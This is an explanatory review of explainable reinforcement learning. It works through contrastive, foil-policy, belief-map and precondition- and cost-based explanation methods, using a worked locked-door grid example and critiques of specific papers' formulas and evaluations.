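# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through contrastive and subgoal-based explanations

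## Policies, plans and the two tests of an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have applied it to games, traffic signals, driving and medical treatment. In many modern systems, the agent's learned rule for choosing actions is stored in a neural network that neither users nor developers can read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field. Some methods show how the agent's course of action differs from the one a user expected. Others name the intermediate steps that the agent is working towards. Both are alternatives to methods that score each part of the agent's input by its influence on the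 decision.

### What the agent learns

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position on a map and whether it is carrying a key. In each state the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

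A policy, usually written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the estimates are good, the agent can simply pick the action with the highest Q-value. A plan is a particular sequence of actions from a starting state, so it is narrower than a policy. People who question an agent's behaviour usually have a plan in mind, since few could write down what they would do in every possible state.

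In a small example, a wall with a locked door stands between an agent and its goal. Further along, the wall has an open gap, but the path through it is partly muddy. Each ordinary move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, a move through mud subtracts 3, and reaching the goal adds 20. Rewards are not discounted, and picking up the key and unlocking the door do not change the total. Having the key is a precondition for unlocking the door, meaning a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out the action. The trained agent walks 4 moves to the key, 4 to the door and 3 to the goal. A user watching it might have expected either of two other plans.

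| Course of action | Moves | Cost | Reaches the goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: key, door, goal | 11 | 11 | yes | 9 |
| User plan A: straight to the locked door, then stop | 4 | 4 | no | −4 |
| User plan B: round by the gap, 3 moves in mud | 9 | 15 | yes | 5 |

The agent's Q-value for its first step towards the key is 9, but this number doesn't represent the key, the lock or the mud. The Q-values at the start also don't determine how good the user's plans are. If the first step towards the gap leads away from the key, its Q-value is 7, because a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after that step. The agent would therefore turn round and fetch the key, which takes two extra moves. Following plan B would instead earn a return of 5, a value the agent never needed to learn.

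Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that it can be impossible to recover an agent's reasons from its values after training. In their example, an agent starts in a state with two actions, one leading up and one leading down. In each of the two states it can reach, one final action gives a reward of 2 and another gives 1. The best return is 2 either way, so the value of the starting state is 2, which does not indicate which way the agent expects to go. The proof covers any problem with more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information while the agent learns, in a second table that holds, for each state and action, the discounted number of visits the agent expects to make to every later state. Multiplying those visits by the rewards and summing the results gives exactly the Q-value, provided that both tables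 start at zero. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which start from random values, though the method still worked well with them in the paper's experiments. Anyone who has only the trained agent can still run it and observe what it does, but this does not explain why it acts that way.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers have worked on what counts as an answer to a why-question for much longer than computer scientists have. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the causal view, on which explaining an event means giving its causes. But events have many causes, and not all of them are explanatory. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the alternative determines which causes are relevant. A drought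 may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought. The explanation for that may be that the Indian government failed to build up food reserves.

The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner had in mind. Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. He modelled it on the controlled experiment, in which researchers look for a cause among the differences between two otherwise similar cases. Lipton rejects a rival account, which explains the fact on its own and then adds that it ruled out the foil, because a good answer for one foil can fail for another. For example, what explains why a runner beat one opponent may not explain why he beat another.

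Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this theory to computer science after surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, opening the window, or letting Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat is a reason to do either.

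Whether the locked door explains the agent's choice also depends on which plan the user had in mind. If it was plan A, the lock explains why the agent fetched the key. If it was plan B, the lock doesn't explain the choice, since a locked door is an equally good reason to go round. The relevant cause is then the mud, which raises the cost of going round to 15, compared with 11 for the agent's plan. Both answers are contrastive explanations, which cite only what separates the fact from the foil. A complete explanation describes the agent's behaviour without referring to any alternative.

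Lipton argues that a contrast is often easier to explain, because the explanation can leave out whatever the two cases share. But a user may ask only "why did it fetch the key?", and someone then has to find out or guess the foil. Taking the foil to be "not fetching it" does not help much, since on Lipton's analysis, as Miller reports it, that amounts to asking for all the causes. Miller also notes that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber dissent, holding that some why-questions have no foil, typically those that people ask out of curiosity rather than surprise.

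Two of the questions Lipton left open matter a good deal for agents. The first is what to cite when several differences work against each other. Plan B, for example, takes two fewer moves than the agent's route, but its mud adds 6 to the cost. The second is how to handle foils that never happened. Lipton's account works most smoothly with two actual cases, such as a year with a famine and a year without one. A user's plan usually hasn't been carried out, so it has to be simulated before anyone can look for the difference.

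Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation compares what happened with a different outcome, the foil, while a counterfactual one supposes a different cause. Saulières describes a counterfactual explanation as one that finds which part of the input would have to change for the output to change. For the agent at the locked door, the contrastive answer to plan B compares two routes through the same world, which cost 15 and 11. The counterfactual answer is that if the muddy cells had been dry, the way round would have cost 9 and the agent would have taken it. Both answers mention the mud, but only the contrastive one depends on what the user expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible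 outcomes, because any change that prevents one produces the other. The same paper criticises the common practice of choosing as the foil the nearest outcome that would alter the model's decision. It argues for a foil that follows the user's own reasoning, as plans A and B do here.

### What explanations refer to

Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as the agent's first step towards the key. A global explanation describes the policy across all states. For example, the agent goes to the key if it doesn't have it, and otherwise goes through the door to the goal. Explanations of a plan fall between the two and have had much less attention. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three earlier surveys and counted 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain whole policies and 11 that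 explain a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

A subgoal is an intermediate state on the way to the goal, such as holding the key or having the door open. A subgoal-based explanation names the subgoals of a course of action, or the subgoal that a given action serves ("it is going left to get the key"). Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal and that they know of no objective method for determining an agent's true one. Explanation methods therefore have to use their own procedures for finding subgoals, and a subgoal that looks sensible to a person may have played no part in the agent's choice.

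A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the agent's output. When the input is an image, the scores can be drawn over it as highlighted regions, forming a saliency map. The scores are typically computed from the network's gradients or by altering parts of the image. At the start of the maze, a saliency map might highlight the key and the door. An ordinary saliency map takes no foil, so a user with plan A in mind would see the same map as a user with plan B in mind.

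### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what drives the agent's behaviour, while its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language processing, but the distinction also applies to agents. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

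When an explanation is itself a rule that can choose actions, such as a small decision tree trained to imitate the network, researchers can test it by running both on the same states and counting how often they pick the same action. *ReShap* (2026) reports this agreement, under the name fidelity, for decision trees and two kinds of regression model, each imitating agents from three training algorithms. The measure is simple, but agreement can be perfect even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose that during training the key always lay in the same corner. The agent may have learned to fetch the key, or it may have learned to visit that corner before going to the door. Both rules choose the same action in every state that came up in training, so on those states a tree that describes a key-fetching agent would agree perfectly with a corner-visiting one, and the difference would appear only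 if the key were moved.

The usual check for saliency maps is erasure, which deletes the highest-scoring parts of the input to see whether the decision changes. All such tests are proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, observes that they rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. It describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would drop the yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will eventually turn up. They would instead ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs.

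Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what people can do, such as predict the agent's behavior, catch its errors or perform the task themselves. Gyevnar and Towers object to the common practice of measuring it by satisfaction ratings, which record opinions. In the simplest test they recommend, participants see a state and an explanation, then choose the action they think the agent will take, and are scored on the share they get right. Single actions can be easy to guess, and they carry little information when a task takes hundreds of moves, so researchers can instead ask participants for the agent's goal or next subgoal.

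*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding test. An AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, and the method is scored by how well the repaired agent performs. The test has no results yet, but earlier work reviewed in the paper gives a reason to include a condition with no explanation. Olson and colleagues found in 2021 that non-experts detected a flaw in a Space Invaders agent 90% of the time after seeing explanations, up from 57%. In a 2023 test with a language model as the predictor, Mills and colleagues found that no explanation method beat having no explanation.

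An explanation can be faithful but useless. A printout of every weight in the agent's network, with the arithmetic that leads to "go left", would be accurate, but a user could do nothing with it. Lipton gives the example of a car that is belching black smoke, where God gives the owner a full and true explanation. Many of the causes it lists also make the car run normally, so removing one of them might just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running as usual would help the owner more.

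An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, yet users do better with them because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Good scores from users are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. The agent that had merely learned to visit the corner is a less contrived example. "It fetches the key to open the door" would help a user predict what the agent will do, and get through the door without the agent, as long as the key stays in its corner. Once somebody moves the key, the user will expect the agent to follow it, but the agent will walk to the empty corner.

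## Simulating the course of action the user asked about

The agent at the locked door never had to learn what plan B would earn, so comparing the two routes requires simulating plan B first. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative, and in only two of them does the alternative come from a user's question. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents the earlier of these two methods. The method constructs a foil policy, which carries out the alternative the user asked about. It then runs the foil policy and the agent's own policy through a model of the environment and reports where the consequences differ.

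### From a question to a foil policy

An agent may represent its situation as coordinates and its aims as numerical rewards, which mean little to most users. Van der Waa and colleagues add two translations. The first maps each state to concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". It can consist of yes-or-no classifiers, one per concept, which developers train while the agent is still exploring. The second takes a state described in these concepts, together with an action, and gives the probability of outcomes such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. Developers label each outcome good or bad so that the explanation can present the two kinds differently. The agent learns from the original states and rewards, so the translations don't affect its behaviour. However, an explanation can mention only the concepts and outcomes that have been defined. In the locked-door world, useful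 concepts would include "has the key", "door open" and "in mud". Without "in mud", no answer about plan B could mention the mud.

The next step turns the user's question into numbers. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then moving up. The alternative amounts to a short rule. Moving right earns a bonus, and once the classifier detects a wall on the right, moving up earns one instead. Training on these bonuses in simulation produces a value function, Q_I, that scores only the actions the user asked about. Adding it to the agent's learned values, Q_t, gives the values of the foil policy:

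Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f the same way the agent chooses from Q_t. It therefore picks the user's action only if that action's bonus is larger than the difference in Q_t between the agent's choice and the user's action.

The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the state the user asked about. Its weight is w = exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from that state and σ is a number the developer sets. The weight is 1 at the starting state, 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, by which point the foil policy behaves like the agent again. Another parameter, ε, determines how far the bonus exceeds the minimum.

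### Plan B and the printed formula

Suppose plan B's first move is over dry ground, the next three are through mud, and the last five are over dry ground again. The table gives the learned values for the first three decisions on that route.

| Where the agent stands | Value of its own choice | Value of plan B's move | Bonus that plan B's move needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 (towards the key) | 7 (towards the gap) | more than 2 |
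| Edge of the mud | 8 (back to the start) | 6 (into the mud) | more than 2 |
| First muddy cell | 9 (onwards to the gap) | 9 (the same move) | none |

Once the agent is in the mud, carrying on is its best option anyway, so plan B needs help only with its first two moves. The paper gives this formula for the reward that trains Q_I, where a_f is the user's action, a_t is the agent's, and γ_f and γ are the discount factors for Q_I and for the agent:

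R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

At the edge of the mud, stepping in gives a reward of −3 and stepping back gives −1. With equal discount factors, a weight of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives [−3 − (−1)] × 1.1 = −2.2. This lowers the value of the user's move from 6 to 3.8, while turning back is still worth 8, so the foil policy becomes less likely to do what the user asked. According to the paper, the reward should compensate for the agent's preference, which requires the opposite sign. A bonus of +2.2 would raise the value of the user's move to 8.2, slightly more than turning back. The sign of the bracket is probably a mistake, since the surrounding text is clear about the purpose.

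Reversing the bracket leaves other problems. At the start, a step towards the key and a step towards the gap both give a reward of −1, so the bracket is zero in either order, even though the learned values differ by 2. That difference comes entirely from later rewards, which R leaves out. Some of the bonus for entering the mud could still reach the first move if Q_I looks far enough ahead. But the formula also conflicts with the paper's account of how far ahead Q_I looks. Van der Waa and colleagues write that setting γ_f to zero forces the agent to take the user's action near the starting state, but in the formula γ_f multiplies the whole reward, so setting it to zero would remove the bonus.

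The bonus could be repaired, in line with its stated purpose, by using the difference between the learned values, which makes it w(1 + ε)[Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)]. If only the bonus on the current move counts, the foil policy takes the user's action wherever w(1 + ε) is greater than 1, which is up to a distance of σ√ln(1 + ε). With σ = 3 and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.93 moves, and the edge of the mud is one move away. At the start, the bonus of 2.2 raises the value of the first step towards the gap to 9.2, so the foil policy takes it. One move later, the weight is 0.895 and the bonus is 1.97, so the step into the mud is worth 7.97, just less than the 8 for turning back. The foil policy returns to the start, gets the full bonus again, and goes back and forth until the simulation ends. With ε = 0.5, the bonus is large enough up to 1.9 moves away. The foil policy then enters the mud, and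 the agent's own values take it through the gap to the goal. Whether plan B succeeds in the explanation can therefore depend on ε, which the user never sees.

### Comparing the consequences

With suitable settings, the method simulates both policies from the same state. In this example it runs each for 11 moves so that both routes can finish. It translates every step into concepts and outcomes and collects them into one set per policy. The agent's set contains holding the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, while the foil's contains walking through mud, passing the gap and reaching the goal.

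Van der Waa and colleagues offer two ways to take the difference. The shorter version lists only the outcomes unique to the agent's policy, which here are holding the key and opening the door. This describes the agent's choice without giving a reason for it, because the mud occurs only under the foil policy. The longer version lists the outcomes unique to either policy, so it includes the mud. Neither version shows how much each outcome matters. From the longer version, the user would learn that the foil policy went through mud, but not that it did so for three moves or that the routes' total penalties were 15 and 11. The user would also not learn that the foil route takes two fewer moves and that the mud outweighs this advantage. If the agent's own route crossed a single muddy cell, "in mud" would be in both policies' sets of outcomes, and both versions would omit it.

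The other method that starts from a user's question comes closer to giving the reason. According to Saulières, Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) train predictors for each type of reward while the agent is learning. They follow the user's proposed actions and then the agent's policy, and compare how much each type of reward contributes to this sequence and to the agent's own. For plan B, this comparison could directly show the extra penalty for the mud if mud had its own reward type.

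Van der Waa and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 82 participants, using a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Participants saw pairs of explanations, picked the one in each pair that best helped them understand the agent, and then said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and plenty of information to little. The researchers caution that the best single action was mostly obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

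The pilot recorded participants' preferences but didn't test whether they understood the agent better, for example by asking them to predict its next move or spot a mistake. The contrastive examples used the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil, so the pilot also didn't test the step that turns a user's question into a policy. Participants' preference for ample information is slightly at odds with the method, which uses contrasts partly to reduce the amount of information.

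### Two ways the simulation can mislead

The simulations need a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Developers can use the environment's own rules if they have them. Otherwise they have to train a model alongside the agent, and its errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues, states that if each step adds an error of at most e and can multiply existing error by as much as L, the total after H steps can grow roughly as eL^H/(L − 1). For example, with e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, summing the errors over the 11 moves of the agent's route gives up to 0.32, or 32 times the error of a single step. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) measures this buildup by running a learned model forward and recording its mean squared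 error at each step. Developers could run the same check before they use a model for explanations.

Even if its average error is low, a model that learns from the agent's experience is likely to be less accurate on the user's route than on the agent's, because the training data contains many examples of what the agent usually does and few of what it avoids. If the agent had the key nearly every time it reached the door in training, the model might have learned that the door always opens. In a simulation of plan A, the agent would then walk through the door and reach the goal in 7 moves, for a return of 13 instead of −4. The explanation would make fetching the key look like a mistake, and it would leave out the lock, which is the correct answer to the user's question.

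When the world model gives probabilities, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most likely transition at each step, but this can hide risks. If every move has a 90% chance of going as intended, all 11 moves go as intended only 31% of the time. A route along the edge of a trap might look safe in the simulation, even if the agent avoids it because it could slip in. The researchers mention building a Markov chain instead, which would keep the less likely branches and their probabilities.

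The other threat is that the foil policy may not do what the user asked. Van der Waa and colleagues present this as an advantage. The foil policy may take a different action if that allows it to perform more of the user's actions later, and because it still chooses actions the way the agent does, it indicates how this agent would realistically behave. But what the agent would do if it leaned towards the user's plan can differ greatly from what would happen if it followed that plan, as Plan A shows. Once the bonus has brought the foil policy to the locked door and faded, the agent's own values lead it back for the key. It then opens the door and reaches the goal, just as the agent does. The shorter set difference is therefore empty, and a user who asked why the agent didn't go straight to the door gets no answer.

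Other researchers impose the foil outright. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) deals with planning programs, which search for a plan using an explicit model of the task. It turns the user's question into a constraint, so the new plan must include what the user asked about. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses a language model to send what-if queries to a simulator, which overrides the agents' policies with the actions in the query. If the user has a definite plan, an override represents it more faithfully, because a bad plan then fails in the simulation as it would in reality. A soft preference is better suited to a request for a tendency, such as keeping further away from the monster.

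### What the agent learned to expect

Even a perfect simulation predicts only what the agent will do, which may differ from the outcomes it learned to expect in training. Those expectations cannot in general be recovered from a trained agent's values, as the earlier proof with two equally good routes showed, so Yau and colleagues record expected visits to later states during training.

They call this table of visits a belief map and write it as H. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, updates a Q-value by moving it a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the latest reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Yau and colleagues update H at the same moment, using the same fraction and the same next action:

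H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results turns this rule into the Q-learning update. So if H reproduces the Q-values before an update, it also reproduces them afterwards. Since both tables start at zero, H reproduces the Q-values throughout training.

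At the locked door, the belief map for the first step towards the key contains each of the agent's 11 moves once. Ten of these have a reward of −1 and the last has a reward of 19, which gives the Q-value of 9. The map for the first step towards the gap contains that step, the step back and the same 11 moves, which gives a Q-value of 7. Yau and colleagues produce a contrastive explanation by subtracting one map from the other. The 11 shared moves cancel, leaving two wasted moves that account for the whole difference of 2.

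The mud does not appear in this explanation. A belief map assumes that the agent returns to its own policy after the first action, so it never includes plan B. It can faithfully explain why the agent didn't take one step towards the gap, but not why it didn't go round. Simulating a foil policy can answer that question, but it is subject to the errors described above.

Belief maps are more useful for finding out what went wrong in training. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with a weak one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The weak agent's map overstated the chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating that agent's play shows its caution but not the mistaken expectation behind it. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, subtracting the maps for the two best actions revealed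 two equally good routes. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck.

Yau and colleagues say that their method suits small problems whose states are easy to display. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody had shown that it scales to complex environments. Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by time instead, so the network predicts each of the next N rewards separately, plus the total of all later rewards. In their example, a drone can take a route worth 3.26 or one worth 3.52. The individual rewards show that the first leads to a single treasure chest at the end and the second to a series of coins. The predictions add up to the Q-value, but again nobody can recover them from the Q-value alone. However, this method does not require training an agent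 from scratch. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games, and the new agents scored close to the originals. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which learns the outcomes to expect at each future step for both the best action and worse ones. Like belief maps, both methods contrast single actions, so they still cannot handle a user's nine-move plan.

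### Writing the foil policy as code

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) has a language model write the foil policy as a program instead of using Q_I. The system uses five instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each with different instructions. A coordinator reads the user's question and selects a tool. If the question calls for a new policy, a coder writes one in Python and the system runs it. If the program crashes, a debugger suggests a fix to the coder. If it runs, an evaluator checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the request and sends the code back if it doesn't. The system stops after a set number of failed attempts, which was ten in the experiments. Finally, an explainer describes the results in words, though its description may not be accurate.

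In the test case, the agent controls two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at target levels. Users can ask what would happen if a pump's voltage were fixed for a period, or if the agent behaved differently, such as "more conservatively". For the second type of question, the system chooses a factor α and moves each new action only that fraction of the way from the previous action to the agent's choice. Neither type requires new code. The coder is for questions about a different strategy, such as replacing the agent with a simple on-off controller between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. This controller set each pump to 8 volts when its tank's error was below zero and to 1 volt otherwise. In the simulation, the level in one tank fell sharply below its target and the other rose above its target. The reward was lower than under the agent, which took over again at 4,200 seconds.

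Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, repeating the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These figures measure only how accurately the coordinator sorted questions, not whether the foil policies were right. To test the policies, the researchers gave the system ten requests for new ones, seven times each, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The debugger substantially reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often kept repeating the same kind of error.

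The evaluator did catch some real mistakes, including a program that only sometimes ran a pump at full power when a tank was low, though it was supposed to do so every time. But the evaluator is also a language model, and a program counted as successful if it ran without errors and the evaluator accepted it. The paper reports no separate check of the accepted programs against the requests, so the low failure rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it might seem. The system also accepts only simple rule-based policies and rejects requests for more advanced controllers.

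Code has a clear advantage over an added value function. A program for plan B would list nine moves and wouldn't depend on a bonus that could run out at the edge of the mud. A user or developer could also read the list and check that it was the right plan, which is hardly possible with a table of Q_I values. The simulation still needs an accurate world model, and Kim and colleagues had a simulator of the tanks.

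### When the user does not state the foil

All of these methods require the alternative the user had in mind, which people often leave out. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly said it was because the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) use this story in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* to introduce two experiments on how people and language models guess the unstated alternative, or foil.

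In the first experiment, 200 people read 15 short scenarios, each ending in an event such as Sally opening a window. One group saw a question like "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the same alternatives without seeing the question. One chose what might happen next, before learning what Sally did, another chose the alternative closest to what had happened, and the last chose what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg call this last judgement hindsight expectation. It best predicted the choices of the group that saw the question, accounting for 67% of the variation, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. Knowing the outcome seems to change which alternatives come to mind. Once people know that Sally opened the window, they may infer that she was hot, which makes turning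 on the air conditioning a more natural alternative.

In the second experiment, four language models answered the same scenarios 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, while random guessing among three options would match in 5 on average. The models had to reply with a single letter, and they might do better if they could reason first. Still, a system built on the best of these models would have started from the wrong foil in a fifth of the scenarios. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly.

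Their results are also evidence against the 2018 pilot's use of the agent's second-best action as the default foil. That action comes from the agent's ranking, whereas people seem to look for what an observer would think could have happened instead. Someone who asks "why did it fetch the key?" after watching the agent unlock the door already knows what the key was for, so plan A is an unlikely foil and plan B is a more likely one. If the system simulates plan A anyway, it will explain the lock to a user who was wondering about the gap.

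## Showing why a user's plan fails or costs more

A user's plan can be worse than the agent's because it never reaches the goal, like plan A, or because it reaches the goal at a higher cost, like plan B. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) presents a method for explaining both cases. The method runs the user's plan in a simulator exactly as given, so there is no foil policy that could drift back to the agent's own behaviour. If an action fails, the method searches for the missing precondition. If the plan works but costs more, it searches for the circumstances that raised the cost of its actions. Both kinds of explanation use concepts that come from users. The fuller version of the paper, published at ICLR in 2022, adds a comparison with saliency maps.

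The method assumes that the agent's plan is the best one and doesn't examine how the agent arrived at it. A correct explanation of why plan A fails therefore establishes only a fact about the task, that unlocking the door takes a key, and not that the agent fetched the key because the door was locked. An agent that had only learned to visit the key's corner would get the same explanation as one that had learned to fetch the key.

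### Turning states into the user's concepts

For each action, the simulator returns the cost and the next state, or a special invalid state if the agent can't carry out the action. The states may be blocks of computer memory or screen images, so the method translates them with one yes-or-no classifier per concept, as van der Waa and colleagues proposed. Developers need examples of states where the concept is true and where it is false to train each classifier. People can provide these examples if the system can draw the states for them, even if the classifier itself works from memory values.

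In the experiments, users did less of this work than the description suggests. The researchers themselves chose ten concepts per screen for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a key. Graduate students supplied the concepts for two modified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. They played the game in a web browser and described the concepts they thought mattered. Six students produced 25 different concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, mainly by how often they came up in the game, and wrote scripts to find examples of each.

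The classifiers were over 99% accurate on average, but they learned from a lot of examples. Most Montezuma concepts had about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, and the Sokoban concepts had around 200 positive examples each. Scripts labelled the examples, so the experiments don't show whether users would be willing to do it by hand.

### Finding the missing precondition

The search starts from the first action in the user's plan that fails and lists every concept that is false at that moment, because the missing precondition must be among them. It then samples other states in which the action succeeds. If a concept is false in one of those states, the action evidently doesn't require it, so the search removes it from the list. The search stops when the sampling budget runs out or the list is empty. If the developers know that the vocabulary is complete, it can also stop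 when one concept is left.

Suppose the user extends plan A by one step, so that the agent walks to the door and tries to unlock it. The vocabulary consists of "next to the door", "has the key", "door open", "in mud" and "at the goal". When unlocking fails, only the first is true, which leaves the other four as candidates for the missing precondition. The search then samples a state in which the agent stands at the closed door with the key and unlocks it. In that state the door isn't open, and the agent is neither in mud nor at the goal, so this sample eliminates those three candidates. The explanation is that unlocking requires the key, which the agent doesn't have.

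The extra step matters because all four moves in the original plan A succeed, and the agent stops at the door. For plans like this, the method adds a final action that works only in goal states. That action's missing precondition could simply be "at the goal", which the user can already see.

Sampling also can't separate concepts that always occur together. If the vocabulary included "the key's cell is empty", this would be true whenever the agent could unlock the door, so the search would keep it along with "has the key". This problem is realistic, since many of the concepts the Sokoban students listed were correlated or even described the same thing. The search also assumes that an action needs all of its preconditions at once. If either of two keys could open the door, developers would have to add a compound concept, "has the red key or the blue key".

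### Adding up the cost

For a plan that works but costs more, the method uses what the researchers call an abstract cost function. For an action a and a set of concepts K, it is the lowest cost of a in any state where all the concepts in K are true:

C_abs(K, a) = min { C(s, a) : every concept in K is true in s }

An explanation attaches to each action in the user's plan a set of concepts that are true when the agent takes that action. The search finds the lowest cost each action can have when its concepts are true, then adds these minimum costs up. If the total is greater than the cost of the agent's plan, the user's plan must cost more. To keep the explanation short, the search first allows one concept per action and picks the one that gives the highest minimum cost. It allows larger sets only if the total is still too low. This procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest explanation.

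Suppose plan B crosses the mud from left to right. The vocabulary determines whether the search can show that plan B costs more than the agent's plan, which costs 11.

| Vocabulary | Six dry moves | Three moves into mud | Total | More than 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in mud", "has the key", "door open" | 6 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 9 | no |
| The same, plus "mud on the right" | 6 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 15 | yes |

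The explanation uses the concept "mud on the right" because the higher cost comes from entering a muddy cell: moving right costs at least 3 when there is mud on the right. The concept "in mud" doesn't work here, because an agent in the last muddy cell can move right, out of the mud, at a cost of only 1. The lowest cost of moving right while in mud is therefore 1.

The sum also gives a way to compare plans when some differences favor one and some favor the other, a problem Lipton left open. Plan B takes two fewer moves, and the total includes both this and the mud. The explanation only has to mention the mud for two of the three muddy moves, since 7 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 13 is more than 11. Mentioning it for one gives exactly 11, which is not enough.

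The search uses only a sample of states, so it can miss the one where an action costs least and set the minimum too high. If the sample left out the last muddy cell, moving right while in mud would appear to cost at least 3. Three of plan B's moves start in mud, so the total would again be 15. The search would then accept the explanation, and the user would reach the right conclusion about plan B from a false rule.

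### Confidence, and gaps in the vocabulary

The method therefore estimates how likely each explanation is to be true. Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and f the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. When the action succeeds in a state where the concept is true, the probability rises to

q / (q + f(1 − q))

A real precondition is always true when the action succeeds, while an irrelevant concept should be true only as often as it is elsewhere. If a concept is true when the action succeeds, this is therefore stronger evidence that it is a precondition when the concept is rare. Starting from q = 0.5, one such success raises q to 0.83 for a concept that is true in 20% of states, but only to 0.51 for one that is true in 95%. The formula for costs has the same form, with f as the share of states in which the action costs at least the stated amount.

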